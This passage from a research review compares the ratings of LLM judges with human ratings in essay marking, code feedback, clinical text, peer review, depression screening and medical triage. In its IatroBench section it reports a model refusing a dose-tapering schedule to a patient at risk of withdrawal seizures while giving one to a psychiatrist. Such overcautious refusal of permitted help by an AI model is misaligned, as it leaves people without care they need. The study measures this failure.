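Judges missed some kinds of mistakes much more often than others. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Mary" in place of "Mary I". Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, also accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

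A judge that is lenient when unsure can still report a pass rate that is too low. The judges that agreed best with people in this study tended to wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted. Under the guessing model, a judge's pass rate is too low whenever the share of right answers exceeds its leniency estimate, which is 69% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Jain and colleagues found the same kind of leniency, which they called "agreeableness", in a study of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments on the students' mistakes, and each model then judged all the models' comments as valid or invalid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the comments from six of the models. The judges accepted nearly all the valid comments but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments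 were accepted by all 14 judges.

Because so few of the comments were invalid, this leniency raises the overall pass rate only slightly. A judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would rate 94.4% of the comments valid when 92.5% were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 14 judges at rejecting invalid comments, with a specificity of 53.5%, but it also had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%, so it would put the pass rate at about 81%, more than 11 points too low. The largest error by any single judge was also an underestimate. Experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

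Jain and colleagues tried three ways of combining the judges. They scored each method by its largest error, in percentage points, in estimating the pass rate of any model whose outputs humans had labeled.

A majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points. Missing data caused much of this error. About 10% of the verdicts were unusable, and because a comment needed eight of 14 votes to be accepted, a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

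A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid, had a maximum error of 2.8 points on the same repaired data. Its specificity was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for majority vote, so it still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid comments.

The third method was a regression that models each judge's errors directly. The share of comments that a judge accepts should equal

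(pass rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − pass rate) × (1 − specificity))

The regression estimates the pass rates, sensitivities and specificities that best fit all 196 combinations of author and judge, while staying close to the values known from human labels. With labels for five models, its largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. With labels for one model, it did about as well as the veto, and with none, its error was 15.8 points.

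These results don't compare the methods on equal terms. The 14.8 comes from unrepaired data, the 2.8 depends on a threshold that the researchers chose using human labels, and the 1.2 requires people to label all the output of five models. The regression also assumes that a judge is equally good at spotting errors in every model's work.

### Clinical texts

A judge can also lean in different directions on different criteria. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, with clinicians at a German university hospital. On summaries of medical reports and nursing notes, they looked most closely at gpt-oss-120b, prompted with example ratings, because it agreed relatively well with the clinicians. Even so, 57.2% of its ratings fell in a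 different category from the clinicians' consensus.

Within each criterion, most of these disagreements went in the same direction. The table gives the average signed error, on a five-point scale, for the five criteria that have figures for both kinds of summary.

| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
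| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge's largest error was on succinctness, which it over-rated by 1.31 points in the report summaries. On the nursing summaries, it under-rated "abstractive" by almost a point and over-rated "cited" by about half a point. Across all seven criteria for the nursing summaries, these two and the five in the table, the errors average −0.05. That average makes the judge look almost perfectly neutral, although it rated thoroughness a full point too low. Over-rating accuracy is probably the most dangerous of these errors, since a clinician may rely on a summary that contains mistakes.

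Pakull and colleagues also tested whether models could find errors in letters that explain cancer specialists' recommendations to patients. Two oncologists checked 710 passages, and a passage counted as faulty if either found a major or critical error. The best judge for this purpose, Qwen3-235B with detailed rules, missed 10.2% of the faulty passages (95% interval 5% to 18%). It also raised many false alarms, so its low miss rate does not mean that it was free of directional bias. A version of the same model that reasons before answering missed 38% with the same rules, and the medical model MedGemma 27B missed 87%.

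In a third test, clinicians and model judges chose between discharge summaries written by doctors and by a model. The clinicians preferred the doctor's version in 84.6% of comparisons, but gpt-oss-120b preferred it in only 66.3%. All six judges leaned towards the machine-written text when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries.

A model can rate machine-written text above human-written text and still score harshly overall. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) had four older models grade replies to 157 questions from prostate cancer patients. The models tended to rate a chatbot's replies above the clinical team's, whereas clinicians rated the chatbot higher only for empathy. Overall, the models gave lower scores than the clinicians did.

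The evidence from rheumatology is very limited but suggests that models rate too leniently. Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, had GPT-5 and three specialists rate an AI tool's treatment advice for ten children's cases on a scale from 1 to 3. GPT-5's average ratings were higher than the specialists' on all four criteria, by 0.1 for factual consistency, 0.2 for safety, 0.4 for acknowledging the patient's preferences and 0.5 for the choice of treatment.

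The specialists differed from each other by as much as GPT-5 differed from them. On safety, one specialist averaged 2.8 and the other two 2.1, so GPT-5's average of 2.5 was within their range. GPT-5 rated higher than every specialist only on treatment and preferences. On factual consistency, the three specialists agreed no better than chance, so the 0.1 offset there means very little. GPT-5 was sometimes the strictest rater. It called two pieces of advice unsafe that all three specialists rated acceptable or better.

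A much larger study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), found almost no bias in either direction. A model checked 1,285 replies that an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic had given to surgical patients. Two physicians had sorted each reply into one of four categories, based on whether the question was one the assistant was meant to handle and whether it had responded properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The model chose the same category as the physicians for 93.1% of the replies.

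On the simpler question of whether a reply was correct, the judge's sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%. It failed 50 replies that the physicians passed and passed 35 that they failed, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.11). Overall, the judge passed 71.1% of replies and the physicians passed 72.2%. The approximate 95% interval for the difference in pass rates is −2.6 to +0.2 percentage points, so the judge may be slightly too strict, but a large bias is unlikely.

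Collaco and colleagues gave their judge approved medical guidance, a step-by-step decision tree and worked examples, and had refined its instructions on 132 test questions. They did not test which of these aids mattered. The judge and the assistant were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a balanced result evidently does not require a different model as the judge.

The small offset also depends on how often the assistant was correct. If 95% of its replies had been correct, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have rated it almost five points too low.

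### Scientific papers

Models are often lenient as peer reviewers, even though the task resembles essay marking in that the judge scores a long text written by people. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the models gave higher scores than the human reviewers did. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points too high, depending on the conference and year, while GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers about half a point too low.

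Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three newer models on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected a third of the papers, accepted a third as posters, and accepted a third as talks, the higher honour. The table gives the median scores.

| | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
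| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini gave significantly higher scores than the human reviewers in every group. GPT-5.4 and Claude matched the reviewers on rejected papers and posters but gave talks lower scores. None of the models reliably distinguished posters from talks, although the human reviewers did.

Other comparisons suggest that much of the leniency comes from models using only a narrow part of the scale. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that model scores clustered between 5 and 8, and that they exceeded human scores least for papers that people rated 7 or above. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports the most extreme result. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear accepts, while two models that read the text without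 the figures averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. The models' averages were close to the human average for clear accepts but more than 3.5 points above it for clear rejections. Adding the figures raised the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

A narrow range of scores may also help explain why studies of related models disagree. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave ICLR papers an average of 6.8 when people gave 4.3, whereas Li and colleagues found GPT-5.4 harsh on papers from the same conference. The two studies used different papers, as well as different model versions and prompts. The conference had accepted three quarters of the ICLR 2025 papers in Li and colleagues' sample, while the human average of 4.3 suggests that the other sample contained many weak papers. A model that compresses the scale, like Judge C,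 can look harsh on Li and colleagues' sample and lenient on the other.

Regression to the mean affects these comparisons too. Conferences use reviewers' scores to select papers, so those chosen for talks include some that happened to get generous reviewers. This may explain some of the apparent harshness of GPT-5.4 and Claude towards them. Gemini's leniency is harder to explain this way because it appeared in all three groups.

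*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used one human review to sort ICLR papers by quality, then compared machine-written reviews with the remaining human ones. The machine-written reviews gave substantially higher scores in every quality band, but these scores barely rose from the weak papers to the strong ones. Both the leniency and the narrow range of scores therefore appear to be real.

### Which tasks go with which direction?

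The same model can rate some kinds of writing too high and others too low. Llama 3.3 70B scored Brazilian essays too high by 3% of the scoring range, English essays too low by 19%, and conference papers too high by 17% to 27%.

The quality of the work is a better guide to whether models rate it too high or too low. Models were most often lenient towards weak work, including invalid programming feedback, vague trivia answers, rejected papers and the poorest Brazilian essays, and most often harsh towards strong work. This pattern holds across several tasks, and it remained when checked against independent human ratings in peer review and two of the four English essay sets. The narrative essays are a clear exception. Score compression alone can't explain the harshness towards many of the English essays, since the models' average scores were far below the human averages on all four sets.

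The judge's task probably matters as well. To reject a programming comment or a scientific paper, a model has to find a specific fault, and if it finds none it is likely to approve. The judge in the Mayo Clinic study had medical guidance to check each reply against, and its specificity was 90%, compared with less than 25% for most judges of programming feedback. But the trivia judges were given the accepted answers and still tended to be lenient when unsure. Qwen3-235B's false alarms on the cancer letters suggest that asking a model to search for errors can make it too harsh, although MedGemma had the same task and missed most of the errors.

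The evidence that models generally mark essays harshly is weaker, because it comes mainly from Sunkavalli's audit. The judges in that audit could write only their marks, without reasoning first, and other set-ups might give different results. Human authorship cannot fully explain the harshness, because people also wrote the conference papers that many models over-rated.

These studies differ in their models, prompts, scales and human raters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Sunkavalli came closest by having 11 model judges mark a sample of the same Portuguese essays again, this time giving one overall mark instead of a mark for each of five criteria. The change made some judges harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores.

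## Do models rate symptoms and medical urgency too high or too low?

On average, most of the models in the main studies rate depression and medical urgency too high, but there are exceptions. Some larger open models slightly underrate depression. ChatGPT Health told most simulated patients with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within a day or two, when they needed emergency care. GPT-4o tended to rate urgency too high for one of two groups of emergency patients, Korean and American, and too low for the other.

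### Depression

Lin's October 2026 study of depression ratings covers an unusually wide range of set-ups. Lin treats a rater as a model plus all the choices needed to get a score from it. Lin used 11 open models, run on a local computer, with 1 to 21 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Each model was tested on two versions of each transcript, one with only the participant's words and one with the whole conversation. Lin used five instructions, such as to fill in the questionnaire on the participant's behalf or to rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist would. The model rated each of the eight symptoms with digits, letters, or the same letters in reverse order. Lin took as the score either the most likely option or the average of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. These choices gave 30 ways to rate the symptoms, and another ten set-ups asked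 for the PHQ-8 total directly. Combining the 40 set-ups with the two transcript versions and 11 models gave 880 raters.

The reference score was the PHQ-8 that each participant filled in before the interview, and 30.2% of the 189 participants screened positive on it. The table gives each model's median over its 80 raters.

| Model | AUC | Offset (PHQ-8 points) | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | +7.3 | 99% |
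| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | +7.2 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | +6.0 | 85% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 0.67 | +5.3 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.70 | +5.0 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | +5.0 | 67% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.63 | +4.6 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.59 | +3.2 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.85 | +0.7 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | −0.4 | 24% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.81 | −0.8 | 14% |

Nine of the 11 models overrated depression, most of them by several points. The three largest models had median offsets within a point of zero. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B is barely larger than Qwen2.5 7B. A small median offset also doesn't make a model safe to use in every set-up. Qwen2.5 14B flagged from 1% to 82% of participants, depending on the set-up.

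Lin used generalizability theory to divide the variance in the summed symptom scores among its sources. The choice of model explained 30.0% of it, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% came from the answer format shifting different models by different amounts. All the components involving participants, including one model rating a particular person higher than other models do, added up to only 31%. These percentages depend on which models are in the sample. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, the choice of model still explained 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variance as stable differences between participants.

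A rater's offset almost determined how many people it flagged. Lin fitted the curve

share flagged = Φ((offset − c) ÷ s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c is the offset at which a rater flags half the participants, and s sets how gradually the share rises. The curve explained 91% of the variance in the share flagged (R² = 0.91). Its slope at the centre, 13 more people per 100 for each extra point, implies that s is about 3 points. A rater 3 points above the centre would therefore flag about 84%, and one more point would add only about 7 people per 100. The close fit is partly built in, as Lin notes, because the same scores determine both the offset and the share flagged. But the same curve, without refitting, also explained 90% of the variance in 86 new interviews.

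The two models with nearly equal AUCs that would flag 24 and 80 people out of 100 are an extreme case. Lin chose them because they differed most among closely matched models in their typical set-ups. Among pairs of raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 and within 0.02 of each other, the median difference in the share of people flagged was 28 percentage points.

Two randomly chosen raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 gave opposite decisions for 40% of participants, and 38 of those 40 percentage points arose because one rater flagged more people than the other. When Lin made the raters flag equal numbers, they still disagreed on 18% of participants. Correcting the offsets can remove the disagreement caused by unequal flagging, but not the disagreement that remains when the raters flag equal numbers.

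### Small changes to the question

Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85 for one model, even though the interviews and symptoms were the same. Models also ranked people less accurately with letters than with digits. The median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

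Another instruction was to rate only what the participant explicitly reported and to treat any other symptom as absent. This lowered the share flagged in 10 of the 11 models, and the median fell by 27 points. Much of the over-rating may therefore come from symptoms that nobody discussed, such as poor appetite. A model must still rate these symptoms, and because "not at all" is the lowest possible answer, any other guess raises the total.

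Raters also over-rated some participants more often than others. They flagged talkative participants more often than quieter ones with the same PHQ-8 total. Among participants below the cut-off, they more often flagged those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A single offset for the whole sample is therefore too small for some groups and too large for others.

### Recalibration with 40 questionnaires

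Lin then tried to correct the raters using questionnaires from 40 participants, and tested each correction on the remaining participants. The table compares the original cut-off with three ways of correcting it. Sensitivity and specificity are medians across raters.

| Decision rule | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Disagreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off of 10 | 61% | 83% | 67% | 40% |
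| Subtract the offset | 75% | 39% | 92% | 18% |
| Flag the same share as the questionnaires | 75% | 56% | 84% | 20% |
| Keep at least 80% of the positive screens | 68% | 78% | 68% | 27% |

Recalibrating the raters to match the share of participants flagged raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement. But only about 30% of participants screened positive, so a rater that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of the time. The original raters did worse than that, and the recalibrated raters did only 5 points better. The recalibrated raters also missed many more of the people who screened positive than the original raters did.

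Lin also applied the offsets from the 189 interviews to the 86 new ones. In the new interviews, a fully automated interviewer replaced the human-controlled one, and software produced the transcripts. Subtracting the old offsets cut the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, although 34% of the new participants screened positive. Cut-offs from the first set worked better, flagging 37%.

The move to new interviews is probably not the main reason for this over-correction. When Lin estimated the offsets from 40 of the new participants instead, the median sensitivity and specificity imply that subtraction would still flag only about 22%. Range compression, where a model's ratings bunch more tightly around their average than the questionnaire totals do, would produce this result. Because the average PHQ-8 total is below the cut-off of 10, subtracting the offset would then correct the average but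 leave too few people above the cut-off.

No clinicians rated these interviews, so the study can't show whether a psychiatrist reading the same transcripts would also have given higher ratings than the participants gave themselves. The models were small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so Lin's results don't show whether the strongest models have the same problem.

### Clock drawings

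The clock-drawing test screens for cognitive impairment. A person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). A low score suggests impairment, so a model that scores a poor drawing too high underestimates the impairment.

In May 2026, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* reported that GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the worst drawings in a set of 597 too high and the best too low. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of the 100 drawings that deserved one. GPT-5 showed the same pattern when it scored 386 drawings from Thailand.

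One of the two explanations the researchers tested was that the models avoided the extremes because they had never seen what a 0 or a 5 looks like. Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score, raised the share of drawings at the top of the scale that GPT-5 scored correctly from 22% to 52%. At the bottom of the scale, the share rose only from 35% to 41%.

When the researchers removed all clinical terms from the prompt, GPT-5 recognized only 5% of the top drawings. This is evidence against the other possible explanation, that medical language made the models cautious.

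For screening, the study counts a score of 3 or less as impaired. Sensitivity was high, from 0.88 to 0.99, but specificity was 0.81 for GPT-5, 0.45 for GPT-5.4, 0.31 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini. Gemini would therefore flag 72% of drawings whose correct score is 4 or 5 as impaired. GPT-5's most common errors, scoring a 0 as 1 and a 5 as 4, don't affect screening because neither moves a drawing across the cut-off.

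How much of this is true compression is less clear, because nothing can score below 0 or above 5, so every error at either end of the scale has to point inwards. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings worth 4 and to 22 of those worth 5. The researchers interpret this as a sign that it could give top scores but didn't when they were deserved. It could equally mean that GPT-5 couldn't tell the two levels apart.

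A better comparison is with a vision model the researchers trained on scored drawings from the same survey. That model's scores erred toward the middle 25.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Errors in the human scores affect both models' results, so regression to the mean can't easily explain the gap. The trained model had the advantage of learning the human raters' habits, though.

### Urgency and the ChatGPT Health test

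Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, and under-triage means rating it as less urgent.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to OpenAI figures cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In February, *Nature Medicine* published the first independent safety test of the product, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026).

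They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one without. They presented each of the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or access to care, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, where only one level was correct.

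| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

Over-triage was more common overall, although the 52% drew the most attention. Of these 480 responses, 119 were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough. Most of the over-triage came from cases that needed no doctor. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of these cases when it had no test results or vital signs, and 34% when it had them.

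The 52% figure also comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient with worsening asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In the asthma case, it often pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The study's supplement adds four more obvious emergencies, which are a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those responses. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate is 17%. The asthma result is a serious failure, but neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the 16 variants of each scenario all describe essentially the same case.

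OpenAI told Pulse, a British news site for doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. It added that it continually updates the model.

### Reruns with other models

It is reasonable to criticize the test's format. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much these rules matter. They used other leading models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region.

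The first experiment used an asthma case written for the study and changed only the form of the answer. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. When they could answer freely, both recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The second experiment used the basic variant of the original 60 vignettes, and here free answers did not help. On the four emergency vignettes, six models under-triaged 17% of cases with the original prompt and 50% when they answered a more natural message in their own words. When they had to choose a letter in reply to the natural message, they under-triaged 21%. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of these four vignettes in the original study.

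The 50% partly reflects how the researchers scored the answers. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. The scale has no such level, so the two LLM judges that converted the answers to letters put them under "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a symptom got worse or a home test gave a certain result. In a real conversation the patient could reply with that information, but a single-message test can't measure whether the follow-up would lead to the right care.

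These experiments show that the 52% figure is not a general property of language models. They do not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because none of them retested it and because removing the answer format from the original wording barely changed the tested models' overall accuracy (81.4% with it, 80.6% without).

### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger set of psychiatric cases produced much less under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. All 15 over-triaged on balance. Of their 786 errors, 763 (97.1%) overstated the urgency.

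The remaining 23 errors were all emergencies that a chatbot had placed one level too low, so no chatbot under-triaged a case at the three lower levels. These errors made up 5.5% of the emergency trials (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% of them right.

GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and was told to include enough detail to justify the intended urgency level, which may have made the emergencies easier to recognize. The researchers therefore also had 50 clinicians rate the cases. The chatbots under-triaged 8.1% of the cases that at least 75% of the clinicians called emergencies. Two clinicians chose the same level for a case only 63% of the time.

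### Emergency departments

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of invented cases by using hospital records. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, they compared seven models' ratings with those of the physicians who had triaged 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. The ratings used the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), so a negative signed error means over-triage.

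All seven models over-triaged on average, by between 0.15 levels for GPT-5 Instant and 0.74 levels for Grok 4.0. GPT-5 Instant's average offset was small because its over- and under-triage errors largely cancelled out, but its weighted kappa was the lowest, at 0.18. DeepSeek v3.1 had the highest kappa, 0.47, and an offset of 0.22 levels.

The same models erred in different directions when they predicted whether a patient needed hospital admission. Qwen 3 correctly identified about 79% of the patients whom physicians admitted but only 57% of those they didn't. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients, although it had rated patients as slightly too urgent on the ESI. A hospital can't assume that a model that over-triages will also err toward admitting patients.

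The physicians had seen the patients, whereas the models had only a written record, sometimes without vital signs. Some of the models' over-triage may be a sensible response to this missing information.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared how nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 triaged 1,505 children in Istanbul, with paediatric specialists as the reference. Grok 3 mostly over-triaged, while the nurses under-triaged more often than they over-triaged.

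The paper's summary percentages don't match its detailed counts. It reports 12.4% over-triage and 34.5% under-triage for the nurses, but its confusion matrix yields 19.6% and 27.3%. It reports 36.3% over-triage for Grok 3, but the text describes 172 children moved from level 3 to level 2 and 426 moved from level 5 to level 4, and these two groups alone make up 39.7%. On the detailed counts, the nurses still tend to under-triage and Grok 3 to over-triage, but the nurses' tendency is much weaker than the paper suggests. Their average error, with over- and under-triage offsetting each other, was only about 0.09 of a level.

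That small average hides large errors in opposite directions, because the nurses, like models, compressed the triage scale. They rated 63% of the level 2 children as less urgent than the specialists did, and 49% of the level 5 children as more urgent. They put 58% of all the children at level 4, while the specialists put 23% there.

Whether a model appears to rate urgency too high or too low also depends on whose triage decisions serve as the reference. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with the same basic approach on two sets of hospital records. Compared with Korean labels that experts had agreed on afterwards, GPT-4o over-triaged 35.2% of patients and under-triaged 12.8%. Compared with the decisions American nurses made when patients arrived, it over-triaged 11.4% and under-triaged 31.8%. The patients and triage scales also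 differed, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

Adding past cases from the same hospital to the prompt can largely remove such a bias. When Lee, Shang and colleagues added 40 American cases, over-triage rose to 23.4% and under-triage fell to 20.3%, while accuracy hardly changed. Choosing the 40 cases most similar to each new patient reduced over-triage to 18.4% and under-triage to 14.3%.

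### Opposite errors at the two ends

In Ramaswamy's paper, ChatGPT Health rated mild cases too urgent and some emergencies not urgent enough, which looks like range compression. One of the paper's reviewers read it the same way, calling the pattern "central tendency bias" in the peer review file and attributing it to the distribution of the training data.

Errors in the middle of the scale suggest that compression is not the explanation. As with the clock drawings, errors at the two ends can only go inwards, so they would look like compression whatever their cause. Errors at the two middle levels can go either way, and compression should move ratings at these levels towards each other. ChatGPT Health's errors mostly went in the opposite direction. When patients needed a doctor within weeks, its advice was not urgent enough 8 times and too urgent once. When they needed one within 24–48 hours,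 its advice was too urgent 35 times and not urgent enough twice.

Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because three physicians had used guidelines to agree on each level. Random errors in their ratings would not be concentrated in one asthma scenario and absent from four other emergencies. The physicians could still have been too strict about a particular case, but that would be a disagreement about standards.

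The choice of vignettes explains more. All the under-triage at the top of the scale came from two emergencies that were still developing, and none came from the four obvious ones. Most of the over-triage at the bottom came from mild cases without test results. With different vignettes, ChatGPT Health could have looked almost uniformly over-cautious, as the chatbots did on the psychiatric cases.

Compression is still a plausible explanation in other cases. Lee, Shang and colleagues found that GPT-4o assigned the most urgent level less often than the American nurses did. Random errors in the specialists' ratings also can't easily explain the Istanbul nurses' preference for level 4, because that preference appears in the nurses' own totals.

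### The costs of the two errors

Under-triage can delay treatment that a patient needs immediately. Over-triage takes staff and beds away from other patients and, outside hospital, sends people to appointments they don't need. Most people would accept several false alarms to avoid one missed emergency, but the acceptable number depends on how crowded the emergency department is.

Specialists in the Istanbul study placed 129 children at level 2, the most urgent level they used. This count is a rough calculation from the paper's sensitivities and specificities, which are consistent with each other.

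| | Urgent children found | Urgent children missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 48 | 81 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 107 | 22 | 27 |
| Grok 3 | 126 | 3 | 213 |

Compared with the nurses, ChatGPT 4o found 59 more urgent children and raised 26 more false alarms, less than one for every two extra children found. Grok 3 would find another 19 children beyond ChatGPT 4o but raise 186 more false alarms, or about ten for each extra child. Grok 3 is the better choice only if missing an urgent child is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital admitted just under half of the 129 children, so not every miss would have led to serious harm.

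The size of an error matters as well as its direction. Telling someone with a sore throat to see a doctor in the next few weeks is a far less serious error than sending them to an emergency department, but both count equally toward an over-triage rate.

There is little evidence on what happens to patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for prospective studies with real patients published up to November 2025. It found four, all of simpler rule-based tools rather than language models. In a Dutch study of one such tool, 60% of the people it over-triaged said they intended to follow its advice.

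## Do models rate harm and security risk too high or too low?

Whether models rate harm and security risk too high or too low depends on the kind of harm and on what their ratings are compared with. Models mostly gave software vulnerabilities higher severity scores than the software's vendors and outside researchers had agreed on. Their errors on toxic language were small, with some models rating it too high and others too low. One model judging medical advice that left out something important looked far too lenient compared with another model's detailed evaluation, but almost unbiased compared with two physicians.

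Harm scales run the opposite way from quality scales, so a lenient judge of harm has a negative signed error. Serious cases are usually rare, which gives a judge many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a serious case. The two errors also hurt different people. In content moderation, a false alarm removes a harmless user's post, and a miss harms the person a post attacks. In software security, a false alarm wastes a developer's time, while a miss leaves the software's users exposed.

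### Medical advice that leaves something out

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios. In most of them, the clinically useful answer conflicts with a model's usual caution. In one, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, every day for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one in all five of its graded replies, although it explained the danger and suggested where to seek a short-term prescription. When the same request came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule every time.

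The benchmark scores replies separately for commission harm (saying something wrong, 0 to 3) and omission harm (leaving out something the person needs, 0 to 4). A reply scores 0 for omission if it gives the user a workable way forward, 3 if it offers only help that the user has already said they can't get, and 4 if it doesn't engage at all. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.16 for commission and 0.79 for omission, so a test of commission alone would have made it look nearly harmless.

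Gemini 3 Flash was the main judge and scored every reply with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored some of the replies using a longer procedure called the structured evaluation. For each reply, it marked six to eight actions that the scenario called for as present, partial or missing, and then scored the harm.

Of the 767 replies with both scores, the structured evaluation found some omission harm in 551, and the main judge gave 477 of those (86.6%) a zero. The judge scored only one of the 767 replies higher than the structured evaluation did. In the alprazolam case, the judge gave all ten replies a zero, with or without a schedule, while the structured evaluation averaged 2.0 for the replies to the patient and 0.2 for those to the psychiatrist.

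Two physicians then scored 100 replies with the judge's rubric. Their agreement with the judge, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.57 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the rubric, which caps the omission harm score at 1 if a reply offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward" within the user's stated constraints. Sending the patient to an emergency department meets that condition. A better judge using the same rubric would have to apply the same cap.

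The rubric is probably only part of the explanation, because other models using the same rubric scored differently. The table shows the main judge's offset against each available reference, on overlapping but different samples of replies.

| Reference | Replies | Main judge's offset |
|---|---|---|
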